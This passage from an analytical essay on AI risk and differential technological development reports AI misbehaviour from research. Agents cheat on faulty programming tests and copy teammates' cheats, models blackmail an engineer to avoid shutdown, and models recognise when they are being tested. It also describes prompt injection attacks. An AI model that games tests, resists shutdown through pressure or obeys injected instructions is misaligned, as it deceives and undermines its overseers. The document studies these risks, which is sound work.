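Agents may behave worse in a group than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but it was told not to write code just to pass the test. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they could see that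 a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the team's records still cheated. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

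The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems of one type, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Even so, the results are a problem for Carlsmith's plan, because automated safety research would probably use large teams of agents that build on each other's work. If one agent found a way to make an unsafe model score well, others might copy it.

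Better training can reduce misbehaviour. In tests based on fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

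The most efficient training material showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, a situation quite different from the tests. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

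Developers cannot train an AI on every situation it will meet, so it matters whether its good behaviour carries over to new ones. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the model's good scores are also hard to trust because it could recognise when it was being tested.

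Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that they do not fully understand why the methods work. They also say that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved, and that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Some training does carry over to new situations, but developers cannot yet rely on this, especially with systems much more capable than those they have tested.

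### Obedient AI and the concentration of power

An aligned superintelligence could reduce almost every other hazard, but one with harmful goals might be impossible to correct. Reliable obedience would remove much of that danger, but it would give enormous power to whoever commanded the system.

Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but the commanders they relied on to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Somebody with a large workforce of obedient AI systems would need far fewer human supporters. A government with such a workforce would likewise have fewer soldiers and officials to persuade if it planned to invade its neighbour. A regime established in either way might last indefinitely if it could also watch everyone and defeat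 every rival.

In April 2026, Anthropic, a private company, had to make a smaller decision of this kind. *AI #163* reports that its model Claude Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mowshowitz thought the company could have used the model to break into almost anything. Anthropic instead shared it with defenders through Project Glasswing. An equally obedient model could have been used for attack or defense, so the outcome depended on the choices of the few people in charge.

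An outsider may also take control of an AI system whose owner has good intentions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the AI reads, such as a web page, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. iAfrica reports that models anyone can download were generally more vulnerable.

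One possible safeguard is an AI that refuses some orders, as the Soviet commanders did. But it would have to judge which orders are legitimate, and its developers would strongly influence that judgement. The more freely it can refuse, the harder it is for people to correct it if its values are wrong.

It is also unclear how many people should have access. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes it easier to guard against a system that escapes control or a terrorist who misuses one. But it also makes a coup easier, because fewer rivals have comparable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension inescapable, and they would rather spread AI more widely, because they worry more about what people will do with it than about AI taking over. Bostrom notes that a pause in AI development could have a similar effect if it exempted national security, because work might move from companies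 to the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual picture of superintelligence is incoherent. They think people should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they argue that humans have always gained power from tools. Modern people would seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors, although human brains have hardly changed. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and people who use AI. They expect AI to far outperform such people at relatively few real tasks. For example, they predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

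They also expect AI to change society over decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises their view as a long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society. If they are right, governments have time to respond as people start to use AI. Slowing research would then achieve little, and might even backfire by denying defenders the tools they need.

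Economic evidence from 2026 fits this view. The journalist Derek Thompson observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work AI had seemed likely to take over.

The evidence on capability fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. For example, Anthropic's model found a weakness in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a person was using the model, which is the kind of partnership they expect. But the researcher was not an expert in that kind of cryptography, so the model must have supplied much of the skill. A person's involvement matters less as AI supplies more of the skill.

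Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from those who adopt AI quickly, as criminals often do. AI companies use their own models long before most of the economy does. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so rules about how customers use AI would not have prevented it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that badly misunderstood its orders would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. This argument is reasonable for obvious failures. But developers have released models that cheat in half of Gray Swan's scenarios, and an AI that behaved well only while people were testing it would not fail at the small jobs.

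*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements resolved the uncertainty, but astronomers had years to take them before the asteroid could arrive. If companies build a superintelligence before researchers know whether the danger is real, people will find out by taking the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting speculative risks aside and to the claim that control is enough without alignment.

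Part of this dispute is about which systems each side means. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress will stop at the world they describe, and they say they do not know what comes after. According to the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Many people would call such a system advanced AI. The essay is therefore strongest as an argument about tools and agents that people adopt gradually. It also explicitly excludes military AI, where obedience to an aggressor could matter most.

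### A table of verdicts

In the table, "speed up" means that earlier arrival would probably lower total existential risk, and "delay" means that it would probably raise it.

| System | Follows good instructions | Follows harmful instructions | Does not reliably follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tool | Speed up: it can detect or block a particular hazard | Depends on the tool: a pathogen designer could empower small groups, but a storm forecast is hard to misuse | Repair it first: faults can kill people, but the tool cannot resist correction |
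| Agent near human level | Speed up, then stay at this level for a time: it can assist safety research before it can take over | Delay: one attacker could direct thousands of skilled agents | Delay: agents may cheat in the safety research that people rely on |
| Superintelligence | Speed up: it could remove most other hazards | Delay: a small group could seize power permanently | Delay: people might never be able to correct it |

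The table is hard to use because nobody knows in advance which column a new system will belong to. A wrong guess about a specialised tool is usually survivable. With superintelligence, even someone who is 90% confident that the system belongs in the first column accepts a 10% chance that it belongs in another. That is about ten times the acceptable risk in Binder's model when the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the deployment risk each year.

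People cannot freely choose which kind of AI to speed up. Much of the research and computing power that improves specialised tools and agents also brings superintelligence closer, so a general policy of speeding up AI speeds up all three.

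## Can the protective parts of AI be sped up on their own?

AI that repairs software and AI that attacks it do not have to improve at the same speed. Several proposals therefore try to speed up only the protective parts of AI. They divide AI by field of research, use, design, or who gets it first. The main objection is that a more capable general model improves the dangerous uses of AI along with the protective ones.

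### Can anyone sort technologies reliably?

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen's examples include submarines that could survive a nuclear attack and fire back, as well as Reagan's missile shield. The submarines let one country devastate another, but they are meant to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war. Whether they make the world safer depends on the country's military doctrine, its relations with its rivals, and how easily it could fire the same missiles first.

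Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) is just as hard to label protective or dangerous. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of it that would let single individuals change the climate drastically. Others consider it a defence against global warming. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, thinks it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and so threaten the food supply of a large share of the world's population.

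Nielsen finds that well-informed people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, but some call a technology obviously defensive while others call the same technology obviously offensive. The disagreement matters because funders already spend money on this strategy, and a wrong classification could add to the danger.

Technologies already in use are easier to judge. Hardly anyone would dispute that flame-retardant building materials are protective. New technologies with long-run effects are the hardest to judge, and they are the ones the strategy is meant for. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups regularly reassess each line of work. Dividing AI into parts also helps, since it is easier to predict what a program that screens DNA orders will do than what AI as a whole will do.

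### Safety research ahead of capability research

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called for differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing research that reduces risk over research that increases it. The idea covers theories and methods as well as technology, so they treated differential technological development as a special case of it.

People can build a dangerous advanced AI once they know how to make it capable, but to build a safe one they also need to know how to give it good goals. If capability research takes 12 years and safety research takes 15, people will be able to build a dangerous AI three years before they can build a safe one. Moving researchers from capability to safety could remove that gap, for example if capability research then took 14 years and safety research took 13.

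Speeding up safety research on its own works only if it is separate enough from capability research. If the safety programme finishes in 13 years but its discoveries help others reach the capability in 10, the dangerous period still lasts three years and begins sooner.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, divides technologies by what people can do with them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He called this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential.

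Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped it keep a decentralised government. Where attack is easy, somebody can offer everyone protection and then stay in charge permanently. d/acc appeals largely because it does not require trusting whoever is in charge. When Buterin asked people online whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, large majorities chose the delay, whoever the monopolist was.

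He looks for defences in four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security, and information. People can agree on who the attacker is more easily in computer security than in information. Almost everyone agrees that someone who breaks into a digital wallet is a thief, but people argue about what counts as misinformation. One defence in the information field is Community Notes, which displays corrections on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

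Buterin returned to the idea in *d/acc* (2025), which imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters clean the air indoors, and pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

Partial defences can combine to shrink an outbreak. In a made-up example, each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people also follow advice that cuts the infections they pass on by 70%, the average falls to about 0.87, and the outbreak shrinks. These defences would work against any airborne virus, whoever made it. Air filters also don't depend on progress in AI, so funding them does not make general AI more capable.

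The idea has attracted some investment. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found technology firms, started a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Buterin accepts that some technologies will be hard to classify but thinks this is true of any useful principle, including freedom. He found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argue that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that, there may not be time to build the defences. He now accepts that speeding up good technologies may not be enough, and would support legal liability for harm and, if that failed, a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

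His historical examples have a related weakness. People reduced smog and let the ozone layer recover only after years of visible damage, and they may not get that chance with an existential catastrophe. His defences also correspond to three ways AI might take over (hacking, releasing a plague and manipulating people), and a superintelligence might find another.

### Speeding up protective uses of AI

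Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the same approach to AI itself. They would speed up tools that help people foresee dangers, cooperate, or deal with a particular risk, without waiting for companies to get round to making them. An AI arms inspector, for example, might check that a country was keeping a treaty without revealing its other military secrets. They suggest several ways to bring such a tool forward:

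- Collect the data it needs. Records of past mistakes could help to train a system that warns decision-makers about new ones.
- Write a benchmark, which gives developers a target and lets them train systems against it automatically.
- Build the software around the model in advance, so that the tool works as soon as a good enough model exists.
- Persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for it.
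- Remove obstacles to its use, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust.

They do not expect to bring any important tool forward by decades. The gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable uses, and perhaps years for neglected ones. Even a small gain could matter if it reverses the order in which two capabilities arrive. If AI will be able to design a new virus 24 months from now and detect one 26 months from now, bringing detection forward by three months would make it arrive first. They suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now.

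Some of these tools could do harm. Tools that help people cooperate could also help a small group take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats more credible.

A funder may also achieve less than it appears to. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that a grant may pay for work that a company would have done anyway. Better AI may also make the work very cheap to repeat later, or make it obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Funders therefore do better to choose tools that are not very profitable to build, and contributions that will outlast one generation of models, such as good datasets.

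Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that proposals for an international AI project have overlooked this approach. Such a project could choose which helpful capabilities to develop first, while holding back dangerous ones such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world.

### Less autonomous designs

Much of the fear of AI concerns agents, but developers could build powerful systems that answer questions without acting. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what people observe, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Researchers could use it to study diseases or AI safety. It could also guard against dangerous agents by estimating how likely each of their actions is to cause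 harm and blocking the riskiest.

Such a guard would have to be extremely strict, because tiny risks add up over millions of actions. It would also have to judge the actions of agents that might be trying to mislead it.

The larger weakness is that people can easily turn a system that answers questions into an agent. They can ask the system which step would best achieve a goal, take that step, report the result and ask again. A short program can automate this. Companies have a strong reason to make this change because an agent can do more work than an adviser.

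Buterin also wants developers to build tools instead of highly autonomous agents. But he thinks societies that let AI run things would outcompete those where people insisted on staying in control. His long-term answer is to connect people's brains to computers, so that humans become part of the superintelligence. Nielsen lists this among technologies that are hard to classify. It might help people keep up with AI, but might also give companies and governments a way to influence what people think.

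Less ambitious choices between designs may still help. Forethought gives the example of an agent assembled from language models, whose workings are more open to inspection than those of an agent trained as a single unit. An early lead for the safer design could last, because later developers build on what already exists. But the richest companies usually decide which designs succeed, and competing with them is expensive. Promoting a new design may also speed up AI as a whole more than promoting a single application would.

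### Earlier access for defenders

Developers can also give the same model to defenders before anyone else. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends releasing the most advanced systems in stages. Public models may be less capable than the best ones, so defenders with the best models could find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example.

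The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can act. If a new model can find 100 serious flaws in a program and the programmers can repair 15 a month, a six-month head start leaves 10 flaws for attackers to use, while a two-month head start leaves 70. Paying for more programmers may therefore protect people as much as a longer head start would.

Defenders can also lose their head start suddenly. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and somebody leaked it online a week later. Somebody has to choose who counts as a defender, and they are less likely to choose a small hospital than a large technology company. Giving defenders a head start doesn't slow general capability, since a company must build the powerful model before sharing it. A few months' lead would help much less against a virus than against a software flaw, because vaccines take longer to deliver than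 software updates.

### Preparing society for a given level of AI

Bernardi and colleagues mainly propose reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They call this adaptation and compare it with climate policy, where governments can cut emissions and also prepare for warming that happens anyway.

Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's names and contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff and letting very few people see sensitive files. It can also limit the damage by storing false documents among the real ones, so a thief doesn't know which designs to trust.

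One reason to prepare in this way is that restrictions on AI become harder to maintain. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. Restrictions can also block good uses, since a model without information about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

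Much of this preparation doesn't make AI more capable, and it is useful whether AI arrives early or late. But it can be slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. It also works better against some dangers than others. Bernardi and colleagues consider a society that gradually hands important decisions to AI. One remedy they suggest is to remove harmful systems from power, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This assumes people could still remove them, which may not be true of a superintelligence.

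### Does general capability feed every part?

A general model that becomes better at reasoning and programming can usually help more with vaccines, software repair and safety research, but also with weapons and fraud. Income from the protective uses can pay for the next model. If everything improves together in this way, speeding up the protective parts means speeding up AI as a whole.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this objection in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the differences between the 26 chat models in their study. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% between the two rankings means they are identical, and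 −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 79% |
| Resists human-written tricks for getting round its safeguards | −31% |
| Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −50% |
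| Avoids agreeing with users just to please them | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability, so developers could do better on many safety tests just by training a larger model.

In the other results, more capable models were no better at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. They were worse at avoiding flattery, and they knew more that could help someone make a weapon. People have to work on these problems separately.

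A poor choice of measure can hide the difference. The Brier score is a common way to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10 because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the correlation between accuracy and the Brier score was about 96%, compared with only 20% for a measure that isolates errors of confidence.

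These models are now old, and the correlations do not show what any particular safety method would do. A property that improves with capability can still be valuable. The correlation only suggests that it would probably have improved without special funding.

Later tests have mostly measured how models behave, and have found weak links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily AI agents turn to dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment tests among its first 21 models. This shrank to −0.16 when 19 newer models were included, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out the original figure.

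*Safety, or Just Capability?* also found that models from different companies could be about equally capable but differ in safety. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve it separately from capability.

"Safety" may still be hard to define. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. Some of the tests may be poor, or the concepts may have several parts. Either way, a funder who pays for a higher score on one safety test may not get a model that is safer in other respects.

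### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback, one of the best-known safety methods, also made AI much more useful. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and other researchers developed the method partly because it is hard to write down exactly what people want.

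The method helped developers make models that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. But in 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with the method and set off a race between companies. Nielsen and many others have argued that some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

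Part of the explanation is that people prefer competent answers, so a model trained to please them also has to become more competent. People also like being told they are right, which could encourage flattery. But Ren and colleagues found nearly the same link between capability and flattery in models before any chat training, so human feedback cannot be the whole cause.

Companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions, so they had a strong commercial reason to look for a method like this. If they would have found one a year later anyway, the safety researchers sped up AI by at most about a year, and they deserve credit for at most a year of better-behaved models.

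### When the defence needs the dangerous technology

Sometimes people can build a defence only with the help of the technology it protects against. In those cases, slowing down may be good before that technology arrives and bad afterwards.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years, and a defence will take another 5 years to develop because researchers need the technology for the work. If there is a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of those 5 years, the total risk is about 4.9%.

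| Policy | Time without a defence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Halve the speed of research before the technology arrives | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Do the same, and use the extra time to prepare | 3 years | 3.0% |
| Halve the speed of research after it arrives | 10 years | 9.6% |

Slowing down before the danger arrives postpones it, but reduces it only if people use the extra time, for example to build factories or train specialists. Slowing down after it arrives leaves the world exposed for twice as long. A law that slowed all research equally could therefore help in one decade and do harm in the next.

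This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to reach superintelligence quickly and deploy it slowly, but the two make different assumptions about when the danger begins. In Bostrom's model, researchers can safely study the finished system before they deploy it. In this example, the danger begins as soon as the technology exists, perhaps because other people can copy or steal it. The better a company can secure a new model, the closer its situation is to Bostrom's.

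Safety research often needs the dangerous technology too. For example, a method for detecting deception is hard to test on a model too weak to deceive anyone. AI companies use this as a reason to build more advanced systems. Nielsen agrees that building them helps the companies align their own systems, but thinks it is probably destabilising because it will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

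AI also arrives in successive generations. Each gives researchers something to study but helps developers build the next, more dangerous one. The best policy after a new model appears may therefore be to speed up work on defences against it while delaying its successor. The case for this would be strongest in the range Carlsmith hopes for, where AI can do much of the safety work but cannot yet take over.

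### A test for a single project

A funder can assess individual projects without classifying AI as a whole, or even a whole field within it. It can ask how much protection a project adds, how much the project speeds up general AI, and how much of the work someone else would soon have done anyway. Forethought similarly weighs the benefit of having a tool earlier against what is lost by having less time to prepare for advanced AI.

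Suppose a program uses AI to screen DNA orders and recognises dangerous sequences even when they are new. Suppose also that the existential risk from engineered viruses is 0.05% a year, and that the program would remove a fifth of it, or 0.01 percentage points a year. Making the program available two years sooner would then prevent 0.02 percentage points of risk.

If the project also brings superintelligence forward by one day, and each year of earlier arrival would raise total risk by half a percentage point, the project adds about 0.0014 points of risk and prevents roughly 15 times as much. But if a company would have released the same program a month later anyway, the project prevents only about 0.0008 points and does slightly more harm than good.

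| The project's effect on timing | Risk prevented | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Program two years sooner, superintelligence one day sooner | 0.02 points | 0.0014 points |
| Program one month sooner, superintelligence one day sooner | 0.0008 points | 0.0014 points |
| Program two years sooner, superintelligence one month sooner | 0.02 points | 0.04 points |

These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. A small program that only accepts or rejects orders would probably speed up general AI by much less than a day. A large new model of how genes work might speed it up more, and could also help an attacker design a virus.

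Nielsen offers a way to judge whether the market would have done safety work anyway. Companies usually improve safety quickly when their own customers suffer obvious and immediate harm. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. Companies do much less when the harm is delayed, hard to measure, or falls on other people. The market would probably supply too little DNA screening, because a laboratory that buys DNA gains little from it, while a pandemic could harm everyone. But if governments required every DNA supplier to screen its orders, suppliers would have their own reason to pay for good screening software, and a charity's money might do more good elsewhere.

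## Can anyone change the pace or the order of development?

Listing AI as a technology to delay is useful only if somebody can delay it. In 2026 leading developers slowed their own work by weeks or months, but competitors were so close behind that this probably did little to change when advanced AI will arrive. A delay of years would require at least the United States and China to agree, and each to check that the other is complying. Changing the order of development is easier, because a funder can pay for better vaccines without stopping anyone else's project.

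Governments also influence the pace of AI without meaning to. Bostrom points out that limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws against laying off workers would probably all slow AI somewhat, whatever their purpose. Anyone deciding on such a policy therefore has reason to ask whether slower AI would be good or bad.

### Have people held back profitable technologies?

When Bostrom recommended early superintelligence in 2002, he assumed that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks this dismisses bans too quickly, because a ban can be worth having even if it isn't foolproof, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

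Nielsen's main example is nuclear power. Public opposition did not end it, but plausibly stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mainly by making them too expensive to develop, without an outright ban. Nielsen responds to the objection that these technologies therefore never had large commercial potential by arguing that such potential is not fixed, because public opinion helps to decide what makes money.

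Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, collected more examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about three decades, although the bacteria kill some 500,000 people a year. Biologists in the 1970s agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, then resumed them under guidelines. Hardly any country has pursued genetically enhancing people, even though doing so might give it an advantage and no global treaty forbids it.

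These cases show that people can delay valuable technologies, sometimes for decades. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few companies were already making fortunes from those technologies, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The cases also show that delay can do harm, since the strep vaccines were protective and fewer nuclear reactors probably meant more coal.

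Still, differential technological development only requires delaying a technology. Even if Bostrom is right that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, a ten-year delay could be possible and useful.

AI also partly fits an exception that Bostrom allowed, for technologies that need rare materials or large factories. The most capable models need huge data centres full of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing these chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China, and similar restrictions continued in 2024. Nielsen, who has talked to people in the industry, thinks a rival might need well over a decade to copy the machines.

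This exception weakens as training becomes cheaper. Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost two years later, which would mean that the cost halves about every seven months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. Control over chips can delay the newest models for a while, but it becomes steadily less effective at keeping any given level of capability out of reach.

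### How slowing down can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Badly written rules could also keep companies busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real danger.

A more serious problem is that the work may continue elsewhere. If careful developers stop, less careful companies or less cooperative countries may take the lead. A pause that exempts national security would move work towards the military, which might focus more on destructive uses and be less competent at alignment.

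A pause can also create an overhang if chips and methods keep improving while nobody trains larger models. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. If companies pause for three years but chip production continues as before, the first run afterwards could use 64 times as much computing power as the last one before the pause. Without the pause, people would have had two intermediate generations of AI to study and adapt to.

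The overhang makes the strongest systems arrive suddenly, but it does not by itself make them arrive sooner than they would have without the pause. The jump would be smaller if the pause also limited chip production, or if manufacturers made fewer chips because demand had fallen. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and nobody can then control who builds one.

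Finally, a pause meant to be temporary may never end. Bostrom compares this to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Officials might likewise postpone the launch each time the planned date arrived, even if each official's preferences were consistent. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they will have little personal need to hurry, and the same will be true of their successors. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but not necessarily if one country or an international body controls the timing.

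A permanent pause would leave people exposed to every danger that AI could have removed. But listing the ways a pause could fail does not show how likely any of them is, and racing can fail too. The risks of a pause also depend heavily on who pauses and why.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares a leading developer that slows down alone, a moratorium imposed by one government, and a prohibition agreed between countries.

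| Kind of pause | Who has to act | What ends it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader uses up its lead | One developer | A competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| Government moratorium | One government | The government lifts it, or progress abroad makes it pointless | Work may move abroad or to the military; poor rules may last too long |
| International prohibition | The United States, China and other countries able to train advanced AI | The countries lift it, or the agreement collapses | Secret projects; oppressive enforcement; a permanent ban |

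Bostrom finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and cannot easily become permanent. If the danger is very clear, the competitor that catches up might also agree to stop. A government can impose a longer pause, but Bostrom thinks such a pause is more likely to last too long if it comes from a popular movement against AI than from a technical judgement. A government could instead allow new systems once they meet a safety standard, although such standards are hard to write precisely.

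Countries could also agree to something much more limited than a prohibition, such as suspending their largest training runs for a fixed period. The United States and China might do this if their projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle.

### What one developer's restraint buys

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. For two weeks in August, it stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to train its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that the Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on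 hold after the two weeks ended.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains such models without live internet access and has its strongest models test whether they can break out. It also says the company's new safety requirements slow model releases.

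Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if progress on safety was not good enough, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

These pauses show that a company can accept some delay under heavy commercial pressure, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much it gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false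 statement would carry legal risk.

Six weeks can be a large part of an AI developer's lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months.

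Suppose the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, and the next would reach it in 27. If only the leader pauses for six months, the other developer gets there first, in month 27, so the pause delays the capability by three months rather than six. If both pause for six months, the leader still gets there first, in month 30.

This example assumes that the second developer does not depend on the first. In practice, competitors learn from published research and may copy or steal models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models. If the leader stops making stronger models, its rivals have no stronger ones to copy or steal from it, so its pause may slow them too. Better security could also lengthen the lead and so allow a longer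 pause.

A leader can still make good use of a few months' lead if safety research progresses quickly once a finished system exists, as Bostrom expects. But that lead is too short for the decades of waiting that are optimal in Binder's model when safety improves slowly.

### Do competitors have to race?

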